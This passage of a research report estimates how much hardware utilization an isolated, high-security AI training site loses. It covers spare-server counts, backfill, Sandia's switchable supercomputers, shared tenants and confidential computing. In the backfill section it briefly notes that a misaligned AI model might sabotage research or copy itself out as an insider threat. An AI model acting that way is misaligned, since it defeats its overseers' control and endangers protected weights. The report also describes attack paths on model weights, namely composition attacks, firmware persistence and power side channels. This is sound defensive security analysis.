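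*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a paper on simulating cluster failures, says that losing one server's results during training can invalidate the other servers' data, so the whole job has to restart from its last checkpoint. Even a memory error in one GPU or a faulty network cable can cause this.

The operator first has to notice the failure and find the machine that caused it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a failure produces a clear error message, the Chinese company behind TikTok detects it in about a minute and finds the machine in another 2 to 15 minutes. More than a tenth of incidents produce no such message, and the job instead hangs, slows down or starts to give impossible numbers. One hang took over an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. In another case, it took more than eight hours of tests to find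 GPUs that were making arithmetic errors without reporting them.

The scheduler then replaces the faulty server with a spare, all the servers load the last checkpoint, and the job repeats the work it had done since that checkpoint. Before ByteDance improved these steps, they often took more than 10 minutes with about 10,000 GPUs. Meanwhile, the failed server goes for repair. Pattabiraman and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which software tests the server and tries to fix it, and a technician takes over if that fails.

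If a spare is ready, the repair can take days without delaying the job. The number of spares a site needs therefore depends on repair time, while the site's lost goodput depends on how long it takes to detect the failure and restart the job.

### How often servers fail

Larger jobs fail more often because they depend on more parts. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on keeping large training runs going through failures, cites a finding by Kokolis and colleagues at Meta that, for jobs with more than 32 GPUs, the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. Doubling a job's GPUs therefore roughly doubles its failure rate, and a failure rate from a cluster of any size can be converted into a rate per server.

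Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers, each with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, that trained a language model with 102 billion parameters. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, or one per server about every 204 days. Meta's earlier and much larger Llama 3 training run, on up to 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, a similar rate of one per eight-GPU server about every 264 days.

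Network links alone could cause nearly as many failures. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first job failure in under half an hour even if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average. At that rate, a server with eight links would lose one about every 228 days.

Other evidence suggests that servers fail less often. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, NVIDIA, 2026) describes a 0.01% failure rate as a daily certainty at more than 10,000 GPUs. If this means 0.01% of GPUs per day, an eight-GPU server would fail only once every 1,250 days. But the figure comes from a talk announcement, not a measurement. One failure per server every 200 days is a reasonable, slightly pessimistic assumption for a large training job.

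A job on 1,000 such servers would fail once every 4.8 hours. Goodput would be about 97% if the job lost 10 minutes to each failure, and 83% if it lost an hour.

The 10 minutes would have to include any repeated work. If saving a checkpoint takes a minute and a restart takes 10, *SPARe*'s formula gives a best interval between checkpoints of about 25 minutes on this site, so a typical failure would also erase about 12 minutes of work. ByteDance avoids most of this loss by saving the job's state after every training step and keeping copies in other servers' memory, which slows training by less than 1%. Its goodput reached 97% in a three-month training run on 9,600 GPUs.

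Lablup reports slower recoveries, with a median downtime of 1.9 hours when the system retried a failed job automatically and 3.3 hours when staff restarted it by hand. If each of the 17 failures had stopped the main run for 1.9 hours, the run would have lost 2.4% of its time. At 3.3 hours each, it would have lost 4.3%. The comparison between automatic and manual restarts is weak because it includes only 12 series of automatic retries, and only four of those got the job running again.

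### The number of spares

Let a job need N servers, each of which fails once every T days on average and takes R days to repair. Then N/T servers fail each day, each is missing for R days, and the average number missing is

m = N × R / T

The actual number varies around this average. If servers fail independently, it follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance that exactly k servers are missing as

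m^k × e^(−m) / k!

The operator adds up these chances, starting from k = 0, until the total reaches the desired cover. At 99% cover, the site runs short of spares 1% of the time. Only the average repair time matters in this calculation, so a few very long repairs have the same effect as many medium ones that total the same number of days.

With 1,000 servers, one failure per server every 200 days and two-day repairs, an average of 10 servers are out of service. Eighteen spares are enough to replace every failed server 99% of the time. If repairs take ten days, an average of 50 are out of service and the site needs 67 spares to meet the same standard.

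| Arrangement | Average number broken | Spares for 99% cover | Spares as a share of the 1,000 servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site of 1,000 servers, two-day repairs | 10 | 18 | 1.8% |
| One site of 1,000 servers, ten-day repairs | 50 | 67 | 6.7% |
| Ten sites of 100 servers, two-day repairs | 10 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Ten sites of 100 servers, ten-day repairs | 50 | 110 | 11.0% |

Slowing repairs from two days to ten raises the total from 1,018 servers to 1,067, or 4.8%. With two-day repairs, an average of 10 of the 18 spares replace broken servers and 8 are free. With ten-day repairs, an average of 50 of the 67 spares replace broken servers and 17 are free. So about 40 of the 49 extra servers make up for ones waiting for repair, which a scheduler can't use for other jobs.

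Allowing a shortage about 1% of the time gives close to the best number of spares if the entire job stops whenever a single server is missing. An extra spare is then worthwhile as long as it saves more work than one server could do by itself. With 1,000 servers, it must therefore reduce the time spent short of machines by at least 0.1 percentage points. By this rule, the site should have 20 spares if repairs take two days and 70 if they take ten. A job that can continue on fewer servers needs fewer spares because it loses much less work during a shortage.

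If repairs take two days, ten separate sites need more than twice as many spares as one large site. Each small site averages one broken server and needs four spares. Most of the time, about three of these are free, but they can't be used at another site that has run out. Even with 40 spares in total, at least one of the ten sites is short 3.6% of the time. Facebook benefited from the same effect by combining the failure reserves of its private pools.

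A developer with several Weight Enclaves, each confined to one facility, would be more like the ten small sites. Spares outside the enclaves would help only if they already met the enclaves' hardware requirements.

Lablup's cluster, which had 60 servers for training and three spares, fits the formula well. At its failure rate, three spares are enough more than 99% of the time if repairs take two days. If repairs took ten days, the cluster would be short of servers about a third of the time and would need eight spares to get back to 99%. Lablup doesn't say why it chose three spares, so the match may be a coincidence.

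### Failures that come together

The Poisson distribution assumes that failures are independent, but some have a common cause. At ByteDance, a failed network switch can cut off 32 machines at once. Wan and colleagues treat this as a rare event, with a chance below 1%, and don't keep enough spares to cover it.

An isolated site of 1,000 servers could keep 32 more spares for this case, raising the total from the 18 it needs for two-day repairs to 50. Keeping a spare switch would be much cheaper, since the 32 servers themselves still work.

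Some servers also fail far more often than others. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from training. Several of these exclusions happened because a server had become slow, so operators also use spares to replace servers that still work. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average and that those from hardware faults can last much longer.

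Pattabiraman and colleagues recommend counting each server's failures and permanently removing any server that fails too often. This reduces the failure rate, but each removal leaves a gap until a new server arrives. A cloud provider can fill the gap from its general stock, but an isolated site would have to wait for a new server to pass the security checks or use up one of its spares.

Diagnosis can also take healthy machines out of use. When ByteDance can't quickly tell which machine has caused a hang, it removes a whole group of machines that work closely together. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, such a group has eight machines, of which only one or two are usually faulty. The company values a fast restart more than keeping the six or seven healthy machines in use. In one case, it removed six machines, and it took several days of tests to find that two were defective. An isolated site that used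 the same method would need enough spares to replace the whole group until the tests ended.

### Why ByteDance needs only four standby machines

ByteDance keeps a few machines on standby with the training software already installed. These machines pass health checks and then wait in a low-power state. Wan and colleagues estimate a machine's daily failure rate and choose enough standbys to cover 99% of cases. This gives two standbys for a job on 128 or 256 machines, three for 512 machines, and four for 1,024 machines, or 0.4% of the job's size.

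This is far below the 18 spares in the example, partly because ByteDance's machines seem to fail less often. If the calculation covers one day of failures, all four results fit a rate of about one failure per machine every 830 days. At one failure every 200 days, the same method would give 11 standbys for 1,024 machines.

The other reason is that ByteDance can refill the standby pool after each failure, presumably from the rest of its fleet, so the standbys only have to last until more machines arrive. An isolated site has no such fleet, so its standbys would have to last until the failed machines were repaired. If repairs took ten days, a job on 1,024 of ByteDance's machines would need 21 spares instead of 4. ByteDance's figure is a good guide to how many spares a job should have ready, but it greatly understates how many an isolated site has to own.

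Wan and colleagues also report that a job resumed up to 10.87 times faster with standbys than with the older method of stopping it and requesting all its machines again. The comparison includes the rare switch failures, for which the four standbys are not enough, and leaves out the time to detect the fault.

Pattabiraman and colleagues divide the reserve into three groups. A few warm standbys belong to the job and can replace a failed server without a new round of scheduling. The working pool holds other servers that are powered on but have no job. The spare pool runs other jobs, which the scheduler interrupts when the training job needs the machines. In the paper's example, a job needs 4,096 servers and has 32 warm standbys, with 4,200 servers in the working pool and 500 in the spare pool. These numbers are illustrative, not Meta's real settings.

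Only the standbys and the idle part of the working pool lower the allocation rate, because the machines in the spare pool already have work. A site could therefore keep a large reserve without lowering its allocation rate much, provided that it has other jobs for the spare pool and can interrupt those jobs quickly. Almost any job would do on a shared site, but the spare pool in a Weight Enclave could run only work that the security rules allow.

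### The Delta supercomputer

Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, provides some of the best public data on GPU failures. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues first studied 1,168 of its GPUs over 855 days in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025). They estimated that a server was available 99.5% of the time, with about seven minutes of downtime a day, and that a large job would need 5–20% more GPUs to make up for failures.

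The newer version of the paper covers 1,056 GPUs and separates two generations. Servers with A100s were available 99.4% of the time, and those with the newer H100s 99.3%. Recovering a server took an average of 0.88 hours for A100s and 2.2 hours for H100s. Cui and colleagues then simulated a month-long job that used all 608 H100s. To be available 99.9% of the time, the job needed 5% more GPUs (31) when recovery took 2.2 hours and 2% more when it took five minutes.

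These percentages measure more than the number of spares, because recovery time in the simulation depends both on how long a checkpoint takes to load and on whether a spare GPU is free. The formula for spares separates the two. The 608 GPUs sit in 152 four-GPU servers, each of which has a critical error about every 292 hours. With recovery in 2.2 hours, an average of 1.1 servers are missing, and six spare servers give 99.9% cover. That is 24 GPUs, not far below the simulation's 31. With five-minute recovery, one spare server with four GPUs would be enough, but the simulation needed about 12 GPUs. Most of those 12 therefore seem to compensate for something other than missing servers, probably the time the job loses in restarts.

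The earlier 5–20% range and the newer 2–5% range come from simulations with different jobs and recovery times, so neither is a general rule for AI clusters.

Delta's measured failure rate was far higher than one per server every 200 days, partly because Cui and colleagues counted every critical error as if it had interrupted the server. But the servers usually returned to service within hours. On average, about 0.7% of them were out of service, close to the 1% in the example with rarer failures and two-day repairs. The number of spares depends on the ratio of repair time to time between failures, so sites with very different failure rates and repair times can need similar reserves.

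Recovery times can vary widely even when the delay has nothing to do with finding a part or admitting a technician. In one incident, an A100's control processor stopped responding, and the server was out of service for 23 hours while it waited for other jobs to finish and for a reboot. In another, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error, and the server was back after two minutes. During testing, a third error, also in memory, persisted for 17 days because no monitoring system triggered a reset.

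### Spares inside a rack

In some newer systems, a spare has to be in the same rack as the machine it replaces. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 combines 72 GPUs in one rack, on 18 removable trays with four GPUs each. Links along the back of the rack connect the GPUs much faster than the ordinary network does. A spare tray in another rack can't use those links, so each rack needs its own spares, and the site loses most of the benefit of sharing spares across a large pool of machines.

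Suppose a job uses 16 of the 18 trays in each rack, and a tray fails once every 400 days because it has half as many GPUs as an ordinary server. With two-day repairs, one spare tray per rack gives 99.7% cover, and the site needs 6% more trays than the job uses. With ten-day repairs, each rack needs two spares for 99% cover, or 12.5% more trays than the job uses.

A job that spans many racks needs even more spares, because every rack has to be complete. With 60 racks and one spare tray in each, at least one rack would be short of trays 17% of the time if repairs take two days. With two spare trays in each and ten-day repairs, at least one would be short 38% of the time. The operator could keep a few complete racks in reserve, or let the job run with fewer trays in the affected rack.

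Complete spare racks would also help when the shared links fail. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists unreliability and downtime of the backplane, which holds these links, among the GB200's issues. A backplane fault can affect otherwise working trays, and spare trays in the same rack wouldn't help.

### What isolation adds to a repair

Isolation doesn't change how often chips fail, and it shouldn't slow most recoveries. The software that detects a failure, starts a standby and loads a checkpoint can run inside the site, and a reboot doesn't require an outside connection.

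Physical repairs, however, can take longer at an isolated site because of the escorts and inspections that Thiergart and colleagues require. A repair that takes two days elsewhere could plausibly take ten if the site waits two days for a cleared technician, a week for a part to pass inspection and a day for final tests. These durations are invented to show how ordinary delays could add up to the ten days in the example.

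The estimate of 67 spares assumes that every repair takes that long, but many failures don't require a replacement part. Wan and colleagues found that, in 19 large training jobs, restarting the job resolved 23% of failures and reverting to an earlier version of the code resolved another 9%. Removing a machine flagged by automatic checks resolved 33%, and some of those machines presumably needed only a reset.

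Delta's records also suggest that few failures require a new GPU. Its A100s had 14,821 critical errors in 895 days, but the operators replaced only four of those GPUs. They replaced two H100s in 146 days. These replacement counts are too small for a precise rate, and they leave out cables, memory modules, power supplies and other parts whose failure can also put a server out of service.

Suppose that 90% of failures on the 1,000-server site need only a reset or a reboot, which takes an hour, and that 10% need a part. If a part takes two days to replace, the average number of servers missing is

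5 × (0.9 × 1/24 + 0.1 × 2) = 1.2

and the site needs four spares. If it takes ten days, the average rises to 5.2 and the site needs 11. Isolation then increases the total number of machines by only 0.7%, compared with 4.8% if every repair slows down. If 30% of failures need a part, the increase is 1.7%. The share of failures that need hands-on work therefore matters as much as how long the work takes.

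A site that inspects spare parts before they are needed can use them as soon as something fails, so inspection doesn't delay the repair. At the rates on Delta, a site with 8,000 GPUs would replace about 29 to 66 of them a year. If new GPUs took 60 days to arrive and pass inspection, a stock of 11 to 19 would be enough 99% of the time, by the same formula as for servers. That is at most 0.24% of the site's GPUs, and far fewer than the 392 GPUs in 49 additional servers. The site would need a similar stock of every other critical part.

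If the site has to destroy failed GPUs instead of returning them to the manufacturer, it loses 29 to 66 a year, or 0.4–0.8% of its total. This raises replacement costs but doesn't leave other machines idle, as long as the site orders new parts early enough.

The more serious risk may be a problem that the site's own staff can't diagnose. Lablup describes a fault in which storage slowed training on about 60 servers, although tests on two to four servers had shown no problem. Five organizations, including NVIDIA's Korean branch and the storage maker VAST Data, shared the cluster's monitoring data and found the cause together. Lablup doubts that any one team could have found it.

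At an air-gapped site, the storage maker's engineers couldn't monitor the data remotely. They would need clearance or an escort, or the site would have to review the records and send some out. Spare servers wouldn't help in the meantime, because the fault would affect them too. If such a fault stopped a job on 1,000 servers for one week, the site would lose as much work as if 19 servers had stood idle all year.

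## How much of the loss can be recovered without ending the isolation?

An isolated site can still use many of its idle machines. The developer can give them other jobs inside the boundary, keep more of its work outside, or move machines back and forth across the boundary. It can also admit other tenants, or rely on encryption in the chips instead of physical separation. These remedies differ widely in how many machines they save and how much they weaken security.

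### Interruptible work inside the boundary

Backfill needs a queue of jobs that can wait, such as small training runs, tests of finished models, and the generation of text for later training. When machines become free, the scheduler starts the highest-priority job that fits. When an urgent job arrives, the scheduler preempts a less important one by signaling it to save a checkpoint, stopping it, and reassigning its machines. The interrupted job goes back into the queue.

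Preemption wastes little time if it is rare. A job that stops twice a day and spends 20 minutes each time on restarting and repeating work loses less than 3% of its time.

Alibaba raises its allocation rate from 68% to 93% by running interruptible jobs from its own departments, so an isolated site could do the same if its security rules allowed enough such work inside.

AI agents could keep the queue full, because they can propose and run experiments at any hour and aren't limited to the number human researchers can propose. But Thiergart and colleagues would keep those experiments outside the Weight Enclave, so the agents would add only their own inference to the load inside it.

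Suppose each agent uses one accelerator in the enclave for inference and three outside it for experiments. On a site with 4,000 accelerators in the enclave and 6,000 outside it, 2,000 agents would use all of the accelerators outside the enclave but only half of those inside. Adding agents would only lengthen the queue for experiments. To use the other 2,000 enclave accelerators, the developer needs training runs or model tests whose code it has already signed.

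Agents can also fill a queue with experiments for which nobody would have bought machines. Let an hour of backfill be worth a fraction v of an hour of urgent work. With Alibaba's rates, the site's useful output is

0.68 + 0.25 × v

If an hour of backfill is worth 0.3 times as much as an hour of the cluster's main work (v = 0.3), useful output is 0.755. Backfill then raises the allocation rate by 37% but useful output by only 11%. A shared cloud could rent the same hours to a company with more valuable work, so backfill recovers only part of the loss from isolation, even if every machine is busy.

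Low-value work is still worth running if its value exceeds the cost of its electricity. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 at full load uses about 1.5 kilowatts, which costs 12 cents an hour at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 9% of the $1.30 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates it costs to own one.

Backfill gives up less security than the other remedies because no outside person, machine or connection enters the site. But it puts more programs near the weights, and a developer eager to fill its enclave might sign code after a hasty review. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned AI model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out, as an insider threat, so filling idle machines with agents increases the number of possible insiders.

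### A smaller secure area

The developer can also reduce the loss by putting only the work that touches protected weights in the enclave and leaving everything else on shared machines.

The earlier example of a developer with 100 independent workloads shows how much this helps. The developer shares a cloud with nine companies of the same size, and each workload needs 100 servers on average. The table shows the result of moving some workloads into an enclave and leaving the rest in the cloud.

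| Workloads in the enclave | Servers needed there | Servers freed in the cloud | Extra servers | Increase for the isolated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,699 | 10,113 | 586 | 6% |
| 50 | 5,494 | 5,056 | 438 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,221 | 1,011 | 210 | 21% |
| 1 | 170 | 101 | 69 | 68% |

A small enclave uses its machines less efficiently than a large one because demand averages out less across few workloads, but it wastes fewer machines in total. The waste shrinks much more slowly than the enclave does. With only a tenth of its workloads inside, a developer still needs more than a third as many extra servers as it would with all of them inside.

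An enclave must also be large enough for its largest protected job. One built for a 4,000-GPU training run needs at least 4,000 GPUs plus spares, even if it has little other work. Capacity is harder to plan for a small enclave, because one unexpected project can double its load.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving more work out of the enclave by having the protected model write only a general plan for an experiment, which less capable models in the rest of the SL5 Network could carry out. This would take fewer enclave machines, but the weaker models may need more attempts, and they also need hardware to run on.

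How much security is lost depends on where the work goes. Moving an experiment to the rest of the SL5 Network relaxes the rules on code but keeps the air gap. It also doesn't restore access to rented machines, which requires moving the work out of the network.

Moving work out of the secure cluster may expose more than it seems to. The draft standard protects the model's weights, along with research methods and software that would help a rival build a comparable model. It also covers the model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which could help an attacker copy the model's abilities. A small experiment may contain no protected weights and still reveal the idea behind the next model. The developer can safely move out only work that would teach a thief little, which may be a small share of its research.

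### Sandia's switchable supercomputers

If the amount of secure work changes, the developer could move machines between the secure cluster and the shared cloud as needed. Sandia National Laboratories, which does research on US nuclear weapons, built supercomputers for this purpose starting in the 1990s.

The first was ASCI Red, built by Intel and in use from late 1996. As Mattson and Henry explain in *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*, the Department of Energy barred any disk that had ever held classified data from outside networks. ASCI Red therefore had two separate disk systems, one at each end of the machine, with a large pool of processors between them. Staff could disconnect either end from the middle, so one end could do unclassified work by itself while the other end and the middle did classified work.

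Eight of the machine's 84 cabinets served only to make these disconnections, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*. In the arrangement that Mattson and Henry thought most likely, a disconnected end had about 22% of the machine's peak speed.

Sandia wanted the same ability in ASCI Red's successor, Red Storm. *Architectural Requirements for the Red Storm Computing System* (Tomkins and Camp, 2003) explains that staff wrote almost all of their programs on the unclassified side but had to run many of the calculations on the classified side. University partners also needed large unclassified runs. Tomkins and Camp thought the only practical way to meet both needs was to switch a large part of the machine between the two sides.

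Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Storm* (2006) describes a supercomputer with 10,368 compute processors. Normally, 2,688 did classified work and another 2,688 did unclassified work, while the 4,992 in the middle could join either side. Each side could therefore have 26% or 74% of the machine. Sandia's *Red Storm Case Study* (2019) reports that staff could also give the whole machine to one side, and that a physical air gap separated the two sides when both were in use.

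Two separate machines, each with 74% as many processors as Red Storm, would need 15,360 processors in total, 48% more than Red Storm had. That difference is the most that switching could save, because it assumes the two sides never need the middle section at the same time.

Switching required Sandia to duplicate the equipment around the processors. Each side had its own 256 nodes for logins and data transfer and more than 200 terabytes of disk. Outside the machine, Sandia set up separate networks, storage clusters and servers for compiling programs (Ballance, Noe and colleagues, 2005, *Red Storm Infrastructure*). Even so, *The Sandia HPC Story* (Ballance, 2008) lists low additional cost and load balancing between the two sides among the advantages of switching. It gives no figure for the idle time saved.

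A changeover took about an hour. ASCI Red could switch without restarting its processors, but in 2008 Red Storm still could not. The middle section would have lost 8% of its time if staff had switched it twice a day, and 1% if they had switched it twice a week.

In *Rev Up Compute Node Reboots*, Walker and Selwood (2025) report cutting the average restart time on an HPE supercomputer from 35.5 minutes to 10.4. They note that fast restarts matter when servers have to move between classified enclaves. Two 10.4-minute restarts a day would take up 1.4% of a server's time. An AI site could accept that loss every night if a restart were enough to make the server safe to use in the other enclave.

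### Erasing machines between uses

Security officials use the term "periods processing" for running work at different secrecy levels on the same machine at different times. The operator must remove everything left over from one period before the next begins.

Sandia kept changeovers simple by using switchable parts that, according to Ballance, held no lasting state the classified side could write to. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia-designed supercomputer ranked world’s most efficient in two of six categories* reports that the processing cabinets contained no hard drives and that staff didn't have to move any disks for a changeover.

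Shared storage was harder. When Sandia prepared Red Storm for several secret projects, its staff concluded that erasing a multi-petabyte file system between projects was not viable, according to slides titled *Dark Storm* (2010). Instead, they tested storage outside the machine, so that each project could have its own. The paper *Dark Storm* (Noe, Ballance and colleagues, 2010) describes building the first of these systems partly from disks that had served the less secret side of Red Storm. Reusing disks in that direction is easy, because the old data is less sensitive than the new.

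Moving hardware out of classified use is much harder. Tomkins and Camp required Sandia to destroy failed classified disks instead of returning them to the manufacturer. Sandia retired ASCI Red in 2005 and reduced it to rubble for security reasons, according to Ballance, even though the machine had switched between classified and unclassified work for years.

A more recent AI machine has also moved in the easy direction, from unclassified to classified work. Los Alamos National Laboratory opened Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, for unclassified research in April 2024. Nextgov's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) reported that the laboratory planned to move part of it to classified work eventually. By May 2025, the whole machine was moving to a classified network. Los Alamos's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science*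 (2025) quotes associate director Mark Chadwick as saying that the move had always been planned and that rapid progress in AI had sped it up.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) also announced plans for another AI machine in 2026, dedicated to basic research. So the laboratory expected to support open science with new hardware rather than by switching part of Venado back and forth. It doesn't cite security as the reason in its announcements.

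Sandia's rule would be hard to follow on modern servers. They contain small management computers, which keep running while the main processors restart, and firmware, the built-in software that starts each device. Both can keep data without power. On the HPE machine that Walker and Selwood studied, which belongs to the same product family as Venado, the management computer stores the messages that each server prints. These messages cover both the shutdown and the next start, so they survive a restart and could include secrets that a program printed.

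Guo and Tomlinson list management computers and startup firmware among the threats to AI data centers. An attacker who changed a server's firmware while it was in open use might still control the server after it moved to the secure side. Restarting the server or clearing the accelerator's memory wouldn't remove the change. The operator would have to compare every piece of firmware with a trusted copy, and some chips may not allow that.

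The accelerators for an SL5 enclave would add one more place to check, because Thiergart and colleagues want them to store cryptographic keys where the server's main processor cannot reach them. This protects the keys from an attacker but may also prevent the operator from confirming that nothing else is stored there.

The draft would probably rule out Red Storm's method for moving servers between an enclave and the internet. Moving them between an enclave and the rest of the SL5 Network looks more feasible. Both are behind the air gap, so any fragment of the weights left on a server would still be inside a guarded network. In the example with agents, moving 1,500 accelerators out of the enclave would leave 2,500 inside and 7,500 outside. The site could then support 2,500 agents instead of 2,000, with every accelerator busy.

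Even slow switching can recover most of the idle time on servers that are rarely needed. The site that owns 1,500 servers, for example, needs the last 500 for only one month a year. If inspecting and erasing them took five days in each direction, the developer would lose ten days out of eleven months and could use the servers elsewhere for about 97% of their idle time. The same procedure would be too slow for a nightly exchange like DeepSeek's between serving and research.

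### Several vetted tenants on one site

Governments already share secure computers among organizations. AWS and Microsoft run cloud regions for classified US government work, separate from their public clouds. Venado serves researchers from all three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Sandia National Laboratories' *National Security Computing Center open for business* describes how Sandia turned one of its weapons computing facilities into a center for wider national security work.

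Such sharing can provide burst capacity without an outside connection. In early 2008, Sandia dedicated Red Storm, an existing secure supercomputer, for several weeks to Operation Burnt Frost, in which the US Navy shot down a failing satellite. Noe and colleagues point out that the new users of Dark Storm, the later high-security version of Red Storm, didn't have to pay for the original machine.

Pooling just a few tenants provides much of the benefit of a larger pool. In the earlier example of small tenants with independent demand, each tenant needs 170 servers alone, 140 in a pool of three, and 122 in a pool of ten. The pool of three therefore achieves over 60% of the saving from the pool of ten.

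Large developers would gain much less. Two developers with 100 independent workloads each would need about 2% fewer servers on a shared site than on separate sites. If each developer's workloads tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.1, the saving would be 5.5%.

Secrecy also limited sharing on Dark Storm. Several people could use it at once only if they worked on the same project. If that project had no job ready, another one couldn't simply use the free processors. Noe and colleagues accepted the lost utilization, writing that "full utilization of the system is less valuable than protecting the information." They were still developing other ways to run the machine, so the restriction may have been temporary.

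Two AI developers on one site would probably insist on at least as much separation, since each would be protecting its models from the other as well as from foreign states. Splitting individual chips between them would be especially risky. In *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*, Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026) divided an H100 into partitions with separate memory and processing blocks. Programs in different partitions still affected each other, because the whole chip slows down when it reaches its power limit. In principle, one developer could use changes in its own speed to infer when the other was busy.

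Developers could share less sensitive resources, such as spare servers. Two sites with 1,000 servers each and ten-day repairs need 134 spares in total if each keeps its own, or 124 if they share one stock. That saves only about 0.5% of all the servers, but neither developer's work would have to run on a machine that the other had used.

Every added tenant brings more people who may enter the site and more software to check. But a site run with a government might vet its staff better than a company could. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest states and leave open whether developers will need government help. A shared site might even be safer for a small developer that can't build and staff its own Level 5 site.

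### Encryption and attestation in the chips

Confidential computing could in principle recover the most, because it would let a developer keep using the pooled cloud. The accelerator decrypts the weights only inside its protected memory, where the cloud provider's software cannot read them. Before sending the weights, the developer requests an attestation from the chip, a signed record of its identity and firmware, and releases the decryption key if the record is correct. When the job ends, the chip erases the key and the data, and the provider can give the machine to another tenant.

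The developer could then rent burst capacity, use the provider's spares and stop paying for machines it doesn't need. It would have to accept some slowdown, since the chip encrypts and decrypts data whenever it leaves or enters protected memory. If this slows each machine by a fraction s, the same work needs 1 / (1 − s) times as many machines. If isolation would increase the number of machines by a fraction x, confidential computing needs fewer as long as

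s < x / (1 + x)

If isolation requires 10% more machines, the break-even slowdown is 9%. If it requires 33% more, the break-even is 25%.

The slowdown from encryption depends on how much data crosses the boundary. A model that answers requests does a lot of arithmetic for each word it takes in or sends out, so encryption should slow it only slightly. The accelerators in a training run exchange far more data, so encryption could slow them much more unless the links between them can encrypt at full speed.

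This slowdown hardly affects the comparison for a developer that follows the draft SL5 standard, because the draft requires encrypted links and protected memory inside a Weight Enclave too. The decision depends mainly on whether the chips' security can replace the enclave's isolation.

Thiergart and colleagues don't think current chips are secure enough. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the server's ordinary processor to isolate memory and check code, so an attacker who breaks that protection could threaten the accelerator too. Commercial designs also aren't meant to stop physical attacks, although somebody with access to a cloud building might open a server and tap the chip's connections.

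The draft describes another weakness, the composition attack, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to get data out. For example, one program might be allowed to copy part of the memory and another to send results over the network. Each passes the check on its own, but together they could send out the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues see two promising approaches. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, leaves the ordinary processor out of the trusted hardware and checks the order of tasks as well as each task. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that these can't leak data, even in combination. This doesn't require help from the chip maker, but it makes the software harder to write. New security features in chips take years to develop.

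Confidential computing may become good enough sooner for models that need less protection. A developer could use it to keep those models in a pooled cloud and reserve the isolated site for the most dangerous ones. A flaw in the chips would then expose the less important weights first.

### Is good scheduling enough?

On the optimistic view, a developer that manages its machines well can isolate them and lose little utilization. A large developer can fill most of its machines with its own work, as Meta, Google and Alibaba do, and agents could supply interruptible jobs around the clock. Most of the recovery would then come from software inside the site, and the developer could keep the cluster isolated.

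The pessimistic view is that a real site would not stop there. Its managers would see expensive machines idle or doing trivial work and ask for exceptions, each of which would reopen a path that isolation was meant to close. A server that moves between networks can carry data across, another tenant's technician can enter the building, and the security of weights in a cloud depends on chips that an attacker may be able to buy and study. Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could wait until staff failed to clean a server.

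Scheduling also reduces what the riskier remedies can add, because the same idle hour can be used only once. At Alibaba's rates, urgent jobs leave 32% of the machines free, and interruptible jobs fill 25 percentage points of that. Moving or sharing machines could fill at most the remaining 7 points, or replace interruptible jobs with more valuable work.

The value of that replacement depends on v, the value of backfill relative to urgent work. If v is 0.9, replacing all the backfill with work as valuable as the urgent jobs would add output equal to 2.5% of the site's capacity. If v is 0.3, it would add 17.5%, and the pressure to open the boundary would be much stronger. A developer deciding how much security to trade for utilization therefore needs to know how valuable its interruptible work is, which even a high allocation rate doesn't measure.
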